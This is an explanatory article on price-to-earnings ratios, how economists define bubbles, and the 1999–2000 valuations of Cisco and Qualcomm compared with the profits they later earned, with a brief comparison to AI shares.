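# Cisco, Qualcomm and the 1999–2000 technology bubble: their price-to-earnings ratios, what survived the crash, and what it says about AI shares

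## What does a price-to-earnings ratio measure, and what is a bubble?

The dot-com bubble was the steep rise of American technology shares in the late 1990s and their collapse after March 2000. Cisco Systems and Qualcomm were two of its best-known shares. Near the peak, investors paid well over a hundred times annual profit for each of them. Both shares then lost more than 80% of their value, although both companies survived and internet and mobile phone use kept growing every year. Investors now compare the bubble with shares in artificial intelligence (AI), which reached a record on 6 October 2026 and fell sharply in the following weeks.

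Cisco sold equipment that directs data across the internet and office networks. Routers made up 41% of its revenue in mid-2000 and switches 40%, according to CNNMoney's *Cisco beats Street* (2000). Qualcomm sold chips and software for phones that used CDMA (code-division multiple access), a method of sharing radio spectrum among phones. More than 75 manufacturers licensed its essential CDMA patents, according to a company statement (Qualcomm, 2000).

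A hundred times profit sounds like too much. Whether it was depends on which profit, and on what happens to that profit afterwards.

### Price, profit and the ratio between them

Alder Pumps, an invented company, has 10 million shares that trade at $60 each. Its market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is $600 million. Over the last four quarters it made a profit of $20 million, or $2 a share. Its price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) is the share price divided by the annual profit per share: 60 / 2 = 30. Dividing $600 million by $20 million gives the same answer. E*TRADE's *Price/Earnings Ratio (P/E ratio)* describes the P/E as the cost of each dollar of annual profit. Morningstar's *Price-to-Earnings (P/E)* defines the inverse, the earnings yield, as 1 divided by the P/E, which is 3.3% for Alder.

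That 30 is a trailing P/E, because it uses profit that Alder has already reported. Analysts expect Alder to earn $3 a share over the next year, so its forward P/E is 20. The forward figure is usually more relevant because a buyer gets next year's profit, but its accuracy depends on the forecast.

A share split lowers the share price but leaves the P/E unchanged. If Alder splits its shares two for one, it has 20 million shares at $30, each earning $1, and the P/E is still 30. Anyone comparing today's $30 with last year's $60 must first halve the old price to get the split-adjusted price. In February 2000 Cisco (2000) announced a two-for-one split, its ninth since it first sold shares to the public in 1990. The new shares were due on 22 March, less than two weeks after the market's peak, so a newspaper price from the day of the peak is twice the split-adjusted one.

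Profit is harder to define than share price. Suppose Alder bought a rival last year and wrote off $4 million of what it paid. Its reported earnings, the profit under standard accounting rules after all charges, are the $20 million above. Its adjusted earnings, which leave out items the company chooses to exclude, are $24 million. Using adjusted earnings lowers the P/E from 30 to 25, although the share price and the business are the same.

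Companies in 2000 called such figures "pro forma", and the gap between pro forma and actual profit could be much wider than Alder's. For the year to 29 July 2000, Cisco (2000) reported pro forma profit of $3.91 billion, or $0.53 a share, and actual profit of $2.67 billion, or $0.36 a share. A share price of 68 times pro forma earnings was therefore 100 times actual earnings. The largest item left out of the pro forma figure was a $1.37 billion write-off of unfinished research at companies Cisco had bought. Cisco described the last quarter's portion of this as a one-time charge, but it had written off $471 million under the same heading the year before, and a cost that recurs every year looks more like a normal business expense. Cisco also left out $531 million of gains on investments, which lowered the pro forma figure.

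Companies could also change which items they left out. Cisco's August results excluded payroll tax on employees' stock options, which was not on its February list of exclusions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, warned companies about pro forma figures in the Federal Register (2001). It accepted that these figures can help investors compare one period with another, but noted that the term "pro forma" had "no defined meaning and no uniform characteristics", so investors might struggle to compare companies.

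### Why a high P/E can be cheap and a low one dear

The usual benchmark for a price-to-earnings ratio is about 15. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, said in a June 2002 debate with the Yale economist Robert Shiller that the American market had averaged just under 15 since 1871, Knowledge at Wharton reported. He said the technology shares in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, averaged around 65 in the late 1990s, while the rest of the index stayed in the 20s.

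Why would anyone pay more than 15? Money that arrives later is worth less today. To an investor who requires a return of 8% a year, $1.08 next year is worth $1 now. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that Alder pays out all its profit to shareholders, that next year's profit is $3 a share, and that profit then grows at a rate g for ever. If investors require a return r, the whole stream of payments is worth

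value per share = 3 / (r − g)

With r at 8% and g at 3%, the share is worth $60, a forward P/E of 20. If growth is 5% instead, the share is worth $100, a forward P/E of 33. It is also worth $100 if growth stays at 3% and the required return falls to 6%. Lower interest rates therefore tend to raise P/Es, as faster growth does, because investors tend to accept lower returns on shares when safe bonds yield less.

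Shares had returned 6.9% a year above inflation from 1802 to 2000. Siegel thought investors might accept 5% in future, because trading had become cheaper, mutual funds made it easy to spread risk, and the economy was steadier. On that basis, Siegel considered a P/E in the low 20s reasonable. This reasoning did not justify a P/E of 65, and Siegel agreed that technology shares had been in a bubble.

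The formula also shows why it is hard to judge whether a very high ratio is justified. With a required return of 8%, permanent growth of 7% justifies a forward P/E of 100, and growth of 7.5% justifies 200, so a difference of half a percentage point in a forecast about the distant future doubles the price. Moreover, 7.5% is not a sensible assumption for permanent growth, because a company that outgrows the economy for long enough ends up larger than the economy. A defensible P/E of 100 has to be based on a forecast of some years of very fast growth followed by an ordinary rate.

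A P/E can also be high because profit is temporarily low. If a strike costs Alder $1.80 a share in one year, profit falls from $2 to $0.20 a share. Pumps will sell as before the next year, so the share price should fall by only about the lost $1.80, to $58.20. The trailing P/E is then 291, although investors who buy at that price are not overpaying.

The reverse case, in which unusually high profit makes a share look cheap, is the one that misleads people. Suppose Alder's customers are oil drillers in a boom, and its profit reaches $6 a share. At a share price of $60, the P/E is 10, which looks cheap. If profit settles at $1 a share after the boom, the buyer has paid 60 times a normal year's earnings. The forward P/E would also have looked low if analysts had assumed the boom would continue, as they tend to do during booms.

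### Fundamental value

All of these cases ask what a share's future cash is worth now. The answer is its fundamental value: what the share is worth given the cash it will pay its owners, discounted to today. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, starts from a single year. Today's price equals next year's expected dividend plus next year's expected price, both discounted by (1 + r). Next year's price depends in the same way on the year after. Substituting repeatedly, out to some year T, gives

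price today = discounted dividends up to year T + discounted resale price in year T

A bond's resale price is zero after it matures, so only its payments count. Because a share never matures, its resale price never drops out of the sum by itself. A buyer may therefore pay more than the dividends are worth in the hope that somebody else will pay even more. Economists call it a bubble when the expectation of selling at a higher price holds a share's price above its fundamental value.

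Suppose Alder's fundamental value is $60 and the share trades at $90. The extra $30 earns no dividends, so investors who require a return of 8% a year will pay it only if they expect it to grow to $32.40 next year and about $65 after ten years. A bubble of this kind has to keep growing, on average, for investors to keep holding the share.

Whether a high price is a bubble depends on why investors pay it as well as how high it is. An investor who pays $90 because of an honest but mistaken forecast of pump sales, and plans to keep the share for life, has overpaid but isn't counting on resale. To an outside observer, this investor looks the same as one who buys to resell at a higher price.

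### Three meanings of one word

Economists do not agree on the definition of a bubble. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey, found many definitions and repeated claims in the literature that most economists prefer a particular one. Three meanings of the word cause most of the confusion about 2000.

One definition of a bubble is overpricing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025) defines it as a gap between the price and the present value of expected dividends. A bubble in this sense need not end in a crash, and some models include bubbles that cannot disappear. The article says that working out fundamental value is often difficult, "if not downright impossible", and gives the example of a house, whose value depends on rents 20, 50 or 100 years away. Investors in 1999 faced the same difficulty in estimating Cisco's profits for 2020.

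In everyday speech a bubble is a steep rise followed by a crash, which is roughly how the historian Charles Kindleberger defined it in 1978. This definition is easy to apply with a price chart, but only after the crash. The chart also doesn't show that the price was ever wrong, because good news can lift a price and later, unrelated bad news can bring it down. Steep rises don't always lead to crashes, either. The Chicago article cites a count of American industries from 1928 to 2012 whose shares had more than doubled within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Of 40 such booms, 21 ended in a fall of at least 40% within two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by 46% on average over the next two years.

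Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, sets a stricter condition. His lecture *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013) takes the common usage of "bubble" to mean "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". The important word is "predictable", because if investors could see the decline coming they would sell at once, and the price would never get so high. Shiller's warning of the technology crash did not impress Fama, who thought that someone will always have predicted the last crash. According to the public radio station WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013), Fama would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough.

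Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) found in *Bubbles for Fama* that, as Fama holds, a sharp rise in an industry's share prices does not on average predict unusually low returns. It does, however, predict a much higher chance of a crash.

*Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) defines a bubble as a state in which news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm, which spreads from person to person and amplifies whatever stories might justify the rise. This definition describes how a price could depart from fundamental value, but not how to tell when one has.

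Cisco and Qualcomm shares rose steeply and then crashed. People still argue about whether they were overpriced given what investors knew at the time, and whether anyone could have predicted when the rise would end.

### The Nasdaq from 1995 to 2002

The Nasdaq composite is an index of the shares that trade on the Nasdaq exchange, where technology companies have always weighed heavily. It took more than four years to climb from 1,000 to 3,000 and about four months to climb from 3,000 to 5,000, by the dates in Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. Its 85.6% gain in 1999 was the largest calendar-year rise of any major American index, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1999 Goes Into the Record Book on Wall Street*. Bebar (1999), in *Nasdaq breaks 4,000*, credited Qualcomm's gains with powering the index's first close above 4,000.

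The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut interest rates three times in the autumn of 1998 and began to raise them only in the last nine months of the climb. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists six increases in the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans, between June 1999 and May 2000. In its statement on the last increase, the Federal Reserve (2000) gave inflation as the reason, because demand was growing faster than even the rapid growth in what the economy could supply.

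The index peaked on 10 March 2000, lost more than half its value by the end of that year, and reached its low in October 2002. AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot-com peak* (2013) put the fall over the same period at 44% for the S&P 500 and 27% for the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of 30 large companies. A recession came in between, which the *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* (2003) dates from March to November 2001. It was published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which keeps the accepted chronology of American recessions.

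| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1995 | Nasdaq closes above 1,000 for the first time | Fox Business |
| 17 November 1998 | Third rate cut in two months, to 4.75% | Federal Reserve |
| 30 June 1999 | First rate rise, to 5.00% | Federal Reserve |
| 24 August 1999 | Rate rises to 5.25% | Federal Reserve |
| 3 November 1999 | Nasdaq closes above 3,000 | Fox Business |
| 16 November 1999 | Rate rises to 5.50% | Federal Reserve |
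| 29 December 1999 | Nasdaq closes above 4,000 | Bebar |
| 2 February 2000 | Rate rises to 5.75% | Federal Reserve |
| 10 March 2000 | Nasdaq peaks at 5,048.62 | AP |
| 21 March 2000 | Rate rises to 6.00% | Federal Reserve |
| 16 May 2000 | Last rate rise, to 6.50% | Federal Reserve |
| End of 2000 | Nasdaq at 2,470.52, down 39% in the year | Nasdaq |
| 3 January 2001 | First of eleven rate cuts that year | Federal Reserve |
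| March 2001 | Recession begins | NBER |
| November 2001 | Recession ends | NBER |
| 11 December 2001 | Rate reaches 1.75% | Federal Reserve |
| 9 October 2002 | Nasdaq bottoms at 1,114.11 | AP |

The Federal Reserve's rate rises fit the crash poorly in both size and timing. Higher rates do lower fundamental value, and they hurt fast growers most. Suppose investors had permanently added the full 1.75 percentage points to the return they required, which is an extreme assumption about an overnight rate. The version of Alder that grows at 3% would fall 26%, from $60 to about $44, and the version that grows at 5% would fall 37%, from $100 to about $63. The Nasdaq's drawdown, the percentage fall from its peak to its later low, was 78%. The index had more than doubled in the year to its peak (Lahart, 2003, *Sorting through the wreckage*), by which time the Federal Reserve had already made four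 of the six rises. In 2001 it cut rates by much more than it had raised them, and the index still went on to lose over half of its remaining value.

The recession does not explain much of it either. It began a year after the peak and lasted eight months, compared with a postwar average of eleven. The Nasdaq reached its low eleven months after the recession ended. The index did not close above its old record until 23 April 2015, when it reached 5,056.06. Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015) pointed to Apple, by then the most valuable company in the United States.

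## How high were the ratios of Cisco and Qualcomm in 1999–2000?

Cisco's shares kept rising for more than two weeks after the Nasdaq peaked, closing at a high of $80.06 on 27 March 2000. That day Cisco overtook Microsoft as the world's most valuable company, at $555.5 billion to $541.6 billion, according to *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Qualcomm's shares had reached their high almost three months earlier, on 3 January, according to Total Real Returns' price history.

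| Measure | Cisco at $80.06 (27 March 2000) | Qualcomm at $175 (30 December 1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing P/E, reported earnings | 232 | 565 |
| Trailing P/E, adjusted earnings | 187 | 285 |
| Forward P/E, adjusted earnings | 144 | 156 |

The Qualcomm price is from two trading days before its closing high, so its ratios at the peak were slightly higher. Even the lowest ratio in the table is more than nine times the American market's long-run average of about 15.

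### Cisco: one share price, many ratios

Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 29, 2000* (2000) gives 3.469 billion shares on 25 February. The two-for-one split in March doubled that to 6.94 billion, and at $80.06 each they were worth $555.4 billion, which agrees with the published market value. Investors on 27 March had seen results up to the end of January, and Cisco's releases give these profits for the four quarters before that:

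| Quarter ending | Reported earnings ($ million) | Adjusted earnings ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | 636 | 649 |
| July 1999 | 605 | 710 |
| October 1999 | 420 | 819 |
| January 2000 | 825 | 906 |
| Four quarters | 2,486 | 3,084 |

Market value divided by these totals is 223 on reported earnings and 180 on adjusted earnings. The ratios in the first table, 232 and 187, are higher because they use profit per "diluted" share, a count that includes the shares employees could obtain through their stock options. Cisco's diluted count for the January quarter was 7.3 billion, about 5% more than the shares in existence.

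Most of the gap between the two profit columns comes from the October quarter, when Cisco wrote off $381 million of unfinished research at companies it had bought. The reported figure is the better guide to what a buyer of the shares was paying for, because Cisco grew partly by buying companies and it makes little sense to count the sales from those purchases but not their cost. Readers who consider the write-off a one-time charge will prefer the adjusted ratio.

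Analysts expected Cisco's earnings per share to grow by 29.5% a year over five years, according to *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000), an article by Jeremy Siegel that the Wall Street Journal published in the week after the Nasdaq's peak. One year of that growth would raise adjusted earnings from $0.428 to $0.555 a share, giving a forward P/E of 144. Cisco's earnings grew faster than that at first. It reported adjusted earnings of $0.14 a share for the quarter to April 2000 and $0.16 for the quarter to July (Cisco, 2000), then $0.18 for the quarter to January 2001 (Cisco, 2001). If the autumn quarter's earnings were between $0.16 and $0.18, the year's total was about $0.65 a share, and a buyer at the peak had paid 123 times the following year's actual earnings.

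Published price-to-earnings ratios for Cisco at its peak range from about 130 to above 200, and nearly all of the difference comes from which measure of profit is used. Mould (2025), in *Is 2025 more bubbly than 1999?*, puts the peak market value at around $550 billion, more than 200 times that year's net income. That calculation uses reported profit for the financial year to July 2000, which was $2.67 billion and gives a ratio of 206. Adjusted profit for the same year was $3.91 billion, which gives 141. Neither ratio is trailing or forward, because the financial year had four months left when the shares peaked. A ratio of about 130 fits adjusted earnings for the year ahead, which give between 123 and 144.

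The choice of day matters less, but it still makes a difference. Siegel's ratio for Cisco, 148, uses prices of 7 March, when the company was worth $452 billion. Over the next 20 days its market value rose by 23%. The choice of price within the peak day makes little difference. The shares touched $82 that morning, according to Elfenbein (2006) in *Cisco's Peak*, before an analyst at the brokerage Edward Jones cut his rating from buy to hold.

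### Qualcomm: a ratio swollen by weak profit

Qualcomm's trailing P/E of 565 was much higher than Cisco's, partly because its profit was temporarily low, as Alder Pumps's was in the year of its strike. Qualcomm (1999) published three profit figures for its financial year to September 1999, the latest that investors had at the peak. The December split turned each share into four, so the table also shows profit per share after the split.

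| Fiscal 1999 profit | $ million | Per share then | Per share after the split | P/E at $175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 201 | $1.24 | $0.31 | 565 |
| Without one-time charges | 420 | $2.46 | $0.615 | 285 |
| Also without the network business | 515 | $2.99 | $0.748 | 234 |

The charges came to $334 million before tax, mostly from the sale of Qualcomm's CDMA network equipment division to the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson in May 1999. They caused a loss for the whole company in the first calendar quarter of that year. The last row also excludes the division's own operating losses, because someone buying the shares in December would never bear them.

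That reasoning is better than Cisco's, because Qualcomm had actually got rid of the business. It was also about to sell its phone factories, which lost $40 million before tax on sales of $1.47 billion in fiscal 1999, while licensing earned $405 million on revenue of $454 million. Excluding the phone losses as well, at Qualcomm's 35% tax rate, lowers the P/E only from 234 to about 223. Losses in the weak divisions could therefore explain why the ratio reached 565, but not why it was still above 200 without them.

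The label "non-recurring" is also somewhat doubtful here. Charges with that label reduced profit in four consecutive quarters, and Qualcomm (2000) warned in January that the sale of its phone business would bring more in the following quarter, although it expected investment gains to exceed them.

A trailing P/E can fall quickly when profit is growing fast. In January's results, reported profit for the October–December quarter was $0.23 a share, up from $0.08 a year earlier. Replacing the old quarter with the new one lowers the trailing P/E at $175 from 565 to about 410.

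The best surviving figure for Qualcomm's forward P/E comes from one analyst's forecasts. Until June 2000, a Bear Stearns analyst expected the company to earn $1.12 a share in 2000 and $1.40 in 2001, judging by the forecast cuts reported in Gregson (2000), *Qualcomm stock responds to analysts estimates*. At a share price of $175, those forecasts give ratios of 156 and 125. These are a single analyst's forecasts from some months after the peak, so 156 is only a rough figure. Unlike the trailing ratios, it puts Qualcomm close to Cisco.

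### How Qualcomm's shares returned 2,619% in 1999

Someone who held $1,000 of Qualcomm shares at the end of 1998 had about $27,000 a year later. Much of the good news behind the rise was real. In March 1999 Qualcomm and Ericsson settled all their legal disputes over CDMA, licensed patents to each other and agreed to support a single CDMA standard for the third generation of mobile phones. Ericsson also took over Qualcomm's loss-making network division. The settlement made it more likely that Qualcomm would collect royalties on the next generation of phones as well as the current one.

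In July 1999 Qualcomm sold 6.9 million new shares at $156.50, raising $1.08 billion (Qualcomm, 1999). It joined the S&P 500 the same year. On 2 November it announced its annual results, said it might sell the phone business, and proposed the four-for-one split. Its chairman, Irwin Jacobs, hoped the split would let "more investors" share in the company's growth (Qualcomm, 1999). The shares rose $35.69 the next day, according to RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm Stock Jumps on Earnings News*. Because Qualcomm made the three announcements together, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the split.

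| Date in 1999 | Price at the time | Price after the four-for-one split |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July (sale of new shares) | $156.50 | $39.13 |
| 3 November | $260.50 | $65.13 |
| Mid-November | $342.88 | $85.72 |
| About 22 December | $485.44 | $121.36 |
| 29 December | $659 | $164.75 |
| 30 December, morning | $700 | $175 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Qualcomm Stock May Need Reality Check* (1999) asked in mid-November whether the bubble had already burst, because the shares had dropped from a recent $406. Qualcomm was then worth $56 billion, and its share price doubled over the next six weeks.

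Qualcomm published no results between 3 November and the end of 1999, but its adjusted P/E rose from 106 to 285 and its reported P/E from 210 to 565. The main news in those eight weeks was the December agreement to sell its phone business to Kyocera of Japan, but that business had lost only $40 million in a year. The rest of the rise came from investors paying more for the same profits.

By then, analysts were raising their price targets to keep up with Qualcomm's shares. J.P. Morgan raised its target from $460 to $570 in December, when the share price reached $485, according to BizWest's *High-flying Qualcomm splits; MedTech's delays hurt stock*. On 29 December, Walter Piecyk of the brokerage PaineWebber began covering the company with a "buy" rating and a target of $1,000, which Bebar reported was for twelve months ahead. The shares rose $156 that day, from $503 to $659, a gain of 31%,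 according to CNNfn's *Techs up, led by Qualcomm* (1999).

According to RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm shares up*, Piecyk thought that 85% of the phones sold at the end of the next decade would use CDMA and that Qualcomm's royalties could reach $20 billion. In fiscal 1999 outside licensees had paid Qualcomm $326 million. Although the only new information was Piecyk's opinion, the day's gain added about $27 billion to Qualcomm's market value, based on roughly 700 million shares after the split. That was seven times the company's annual revenue.

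CNNfn's *Qualcomm extends gains* (1999) reported that the price touched $739 the next morning before falling back to around $700. The split took effect after that day's close, and the target became $250. At $250, Qualcomm would have traded at about 800 times its reported earnings for fiscal 1999. CNN Money (2004) noted that the stock never reached that price.

### Siegel's "sucker bet"

Jeremy Siegel had spent years persuading Americans to own shares through his book *Stocks for the Long Run*, but in March 2000 he wrote an article whose headline called large technology shares a sucker bet. He examined the 33 companies worth more than $85 billion on 7 March. Eighteen were technology companies, and nine of those traded at more than 100 times earnings. The last two columns of his table show what the P/E would become if analysts' growth forecasts came true for five years and for ten.

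| Company | P/E on 1999 earnings | Market value ($ billion) | Forecast growth per year | P/E in 5 years | P/E in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 148.4 | 452 | 29.5% | 73.9 | 40.9 |
| AOL/Time Warner | 217.4 | 232 | 31.5% | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| Oracle | 152.9 | 211 | 24.9% | 91.3 | 60.5 |
| Nortel Networks | 105.6 | 167 | 20.7% | 74.5 | 58.4 |
| Sun Microsystems | 119.0 | 149 | 21.1% | 82.8 | 64.0 |
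| EMC | 115.4 | 130 | 31.1% | 54.0 | 28.1 |
| JDS Uniphase | 668.3 | 99 | 44.0% | 195.5 | 63.5 |
| Qualcomm | 166.8 | 91 | 37.3% | 61.8 | 25.5 |
| Yahoo! | 623.2 | 90 | 55.9% | 122.6 | 26.8 |
| 15 large non-technology companies | 30.4 | 2,361 | 13.7% | 23.8 | 20.3 |
| S&P 500 | 28.6 | 11,281 | 12.5% | 23.8 | 21.3 |

Siegel assumed that people who bought such volatile shares wanted a return of 15% a year. If the shares pay little or no dividend, the price has to rise by 15% a year to provide it, and the P/E falls when profit grows faster than that. Between the fifth year and the tenth, Cisco's price would double (1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01) while its profit would multiply by 3.64 (1.295 to the fifth power), taking the P/E from 73.9 to about 41. So even after ten years of profit growth at 29.5%, Cisco's buyers would have earned their 15% only if somebody in 2010 was willing to pay about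 twice the index's ratio for their shares.

Siegel doubted that such growth would last. According to him, a company's ability to sustain double-digit growth drops sharply once it is among the 50 largest by market value. Schlumberger, an oilfield-service company, grew 35% a year through the 1970s, but an investor who bought it in 1980 would have been disappointed. Microsoft had grown by more than 40% a year for a decade, but only became one of the largest companies in 1993. No large company, he wrote, had ever later justified a P/E anywhere near 100. He argued that such large profits attract rivals, whose competition reduces margins.

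This argument depends heavily on the 15% return. Siegel used 10% for the non-technology companies. If Cisco's buyers had also been content with 10%, its P/E after ten years would have been about 27, not far above the 21 he projected for the index. An optimist who expected ten years of 29.5% growth could have accepted that.

On the other hand, Siegel used generous profit figures. His market value and P/E for Cisco imply earnings of $3.05 billion, close to the adjusted total of $3.08 billion and well above the reported $2.49 billion. For Qualcomm they imply $546 million, close to its profit of $563 million before one-time charges over the four quarters to December 1999 and well above the $329 million after them. On reported earnings, the ratios on 7 March were about 182 for Cisco and 277 for Qualcomm.

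Knowledge at Wharton (2001) reported that a year later Yahoo!'s shares had fallen by 92% but still traded at about 136 times earnings. The fall in price alone would have cut the ratio from 623 to about 50, so earnings must have fallen by more than 60% too.

### The technology sector and the S&P 500

Cisco's P/E was five times that of the index in Siegel's table, and Qualcomm's was almost six times. How expensive the rest of the technology sector was depends on how the average is calculated. In *A Retrospective on the Stock Market in 2000*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Carlson and Pelz (2001) give Siegel's average P/E as 125.9 for the 18 technology giants and 208.2 for those with P/Es above 100.

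The 208.2 is an average of the nine ratios, weighted by market value, and two companies distort it. JDS Uniphase and Yahoo! made up 12% of the group's value but contribute over a third of the average, because their tiny profits gave them enormous ratios. An investor who bought all nine companies outright would have paid $1,621 billion for $10.3 billion of annual profit, which is a P/E of 157. That number is more meaningful, and index providers normally calculate an index's P/E this way. The nine companies' combined value equalled 14% of the S&P 500's, but their combined profit was less than 3% of the index's.

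For the S&P 500 itself the published figures for 2000 range from just below 25 to about 50:

| Source | Period | S&P 500 P/E | Earnings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel's 2000 article | 7 March 2000 | 28.6 | Calendar 1999; adjusted, to judge by Cisco and Qualcomm |
| Carlson and Pelz | December 2000 | Just below 25 | Trailing four quarters |
| Siegel in 2002 | "Peak" | About 50 | None given |
| Siegel in 2024 | March 2000 | Over 30 | None given |

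The 2024 figure, from Daniel (2024), *The Wharton professor who called tech stocks a 'sucker's bet' in 2000*, agrees well enough with the article of 2000, but the 2002 figure, which Knowledge at Wharton reported from Siegel's debate with Shiller, does not. Siegel said in that debate that technology made up more than 30% of the index, and he gave P/E ratios of 65 for technology and in the 20s for the rest. At those ratios, $30 in technology would earn $0.46 a year, and $70 in the rest, at 25 times earnings, would earn $2.80. The whole $100 would earn $3.26, a P/E of 31. Even with the rest of the market at 29 times earnings, the overall P/E would be only 35.

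So a ratio of 50 can't be right for March 2000 if his other numbers are. Siegel may have been thinking of a later date, when the recession had cut profits faster than share prices. An index P/E can keep rising in a slump for the same reason that Alder's did during its strike. For comparing a later market with "the peak of the dot-com bubble", the right figure for the S&P 500 is about 30.

He also gave lower figures for technology shares over the years: 126 in 2000, 65 in 2002 and about double the index, or a little over 60, in 2024. The 126 covers only the 18 largest companies and is a kind of average that a few extreme ratios can inflate. The 65 covers all 81 technology companies in the S&P 500. The ratios of Cisco and Qualcomm were far above those of the index and the broader sector, but fairly typical of the technology giants of March 2000.

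## What growth did those prices assume, and what growth came?

Suppose someone pays $200 for a share that earns $1 a year and wants a return of 10% a year. The share pays no dividends, so its price must reach $519 after ten years. If the company has become an ordinary one by then and investors pay 20 times earnings for it, the share must earn $25.94. Profit per share has to rise 26-fold in ten years, which is 38.5% a year.

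The same steps work for any starting ratio:

g = (1 + r) × (P/E today ÷ P/E in year n)^(1/n) − 1

Here g is the yearly growth in profit per share that the buyer needs, r is the return the buyer wants, and n is the number of years. The first factor is the growth needed if the P/E never changes, and the second is the extra growth needed to offset the fall in the P/E. In the example the first factor is 1.10 and the second is 1.26, so most of the growth only offsets the falling P/E. Even a buyer who wanted no return would need profit per share to grow by 26% a year.

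| Starting P/E (ending at 20) | 10 years, 10% return | 10 years, 5% return | 10 years, 15% return | 20 years, 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38.5% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| 150 | 34.6% | 28.4% | 40.7% | 21.7% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 7.4% | 17.6% | 11.2% |

A price-to-earnings ratio of 25 is a little below that of the S&P 500 in March 2000, and growth of 12.5% a year is fast but not unheard of. A share priced at 150 times earnings is a quarter cheaper than one at 200 times, but the annual growth needed to justify its price is only four percentage points lower.

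Extending the horizon from ten years to twenty cuts the required growth rate from 38.5% to 23.4% a year, but profit then has to rise 67-fold instead of 26-fold. Over ten years, the required rate falls from 38.5% to 29.2% if investors at the end will pay 40 times earnings instead of 20.

Leaving out dividends makes little difference to the required growth when the price-to-earnings ratio is high. A company at 200 times earnings that paid out half its profit would yield 0.25% a year. At 25 times earnings, the same policy would yield 2% and lower the required growth to roughly 10.5%. Neither Cisco nor Qualcomm paid a dividend in 2000.

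### What Cisco and Qualcomm had to achieve

Near the peak, Cisco's trailing P/E on adjusted earnings was 187 and Qualcomm's was 285. For a buyer at those prices to earn 10% a year over ten years, with the P/E at 20 by the end, Cisco's earnings per share had to grow by 38% a year and Qualcomm's by 43%. On reported earnings, the P/Es were 232 and 565, and the required growth was 41% and 54% a year.

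Cisco was worth $555 billion at its peak, and growth of 10% a year would have taken that to $1.44 trillion by 2010. At 20 times earnings, a company worth that much makes an annual profit of $72 billion. Sixteen years later, in the year to July 2026, Cisco's total sales were $63.3 billion, according to Cisco (2026).

In 2000, a growth rate of 38% was in line with Cisco's recent record. Its sales rose from $6.5 billion in fiscal 1997 to $18.9 billion in fiscal 2000, or 43% a year (Cisco, 2001), and its adjusted profit grew by 40% a year. Profit per share grew more slowly, at 32% a year, because the number of shares rose by 18% over the three years. Analysts projected sales growth of more than 35% a year for the next two years, Sherwood News reported, and Paul Weinstein of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston predicted that Cisco would be the first company worth $1 trillion.

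Siegel used five-year growth forecasts of 29.5% a year for Cisco and 37.3% for Qualcomm. Even if growth had continued at those rates for ten years, and the shares had then traded at 20 times earnings, a buyer at the peak would have made only 3.6% a year on Cisco and 5.3% on Qualcomm.

### The profits that came

Cisco's sales grew 9.9% a year in the decade after the peak, almost three times the market's 3.4%, according to Schwartz and Attia (2023) in *What Cisco Teaches Us for Today's AI Darling, Nvidia*. Growth at that rate multiplies sales by 2.6 in ten years, but the price at the peak required adjusted profit to multiply by 24. Cisco would have had to make more than nine times as much profit on each dollar of sales. Its adjusted profit was already 21% of sales in fiscal 2000, so profit would have had to be well over 100% of sales.

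| | Fiscal 2000 profit | Profit about a decade later | Growth per year | Fiscal 2025 profit | Growth per year since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $2.67 billion | $10.0 billion (fiscal 2013) | 10.7% | $10.2 billion | 5.5% |
| Qualcomm | $0.67 billion | $3.25 billion (fiscal 2010) | 17.1% | $5.54 billion | 8.8% |

These are reported profits. Cisco's *Annual Report 2013* (2013) called that year's $10.0 billion a record, so profit in fiscal 2010 must have been lower, and growth over the ten years to fiscal 2010 cannot have been more than about 14% a year. Cisco earned almost exactly as much in fiscal 2025 as in fiscal 2013. Profit rose to $13.3 billion in fiscal 2026, although about $1.4 billion of that, before tax, came from gains on investments.

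Sales slowed too. Mould puts Cisco's sales growth since 2000 at 4.5% a year, less than half the rate of the first decade.

Profit per share grew faster than total profit because Cisco spent heavily buying back its own shares. Its diluted share count fell from 7.4 billion in fiscal 2000 to 4.0 billion in fiscal 2026. Over the 25 years to fiscal 2025, profit per share rose from $0.36 to $2.55, or 8.1% a year.

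Qualcomm's record is better, but harder to measure because the growth rate depends on the starting year. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2001) gives a reported profit of $670 million for fiscal 2000, and Ticker League, a share-data site, gives $3.25 billion for fiscal 2010, which is growth of 17% a year. Growth from fiscal 1999 to fiscal 2010 was 29% a year, but most of the difference comes from one-time charges in fiscal 1999. Without those charges and the network business, growth over the same eleven years was 18% a year. All of these rates are well below the 43% that the price required.

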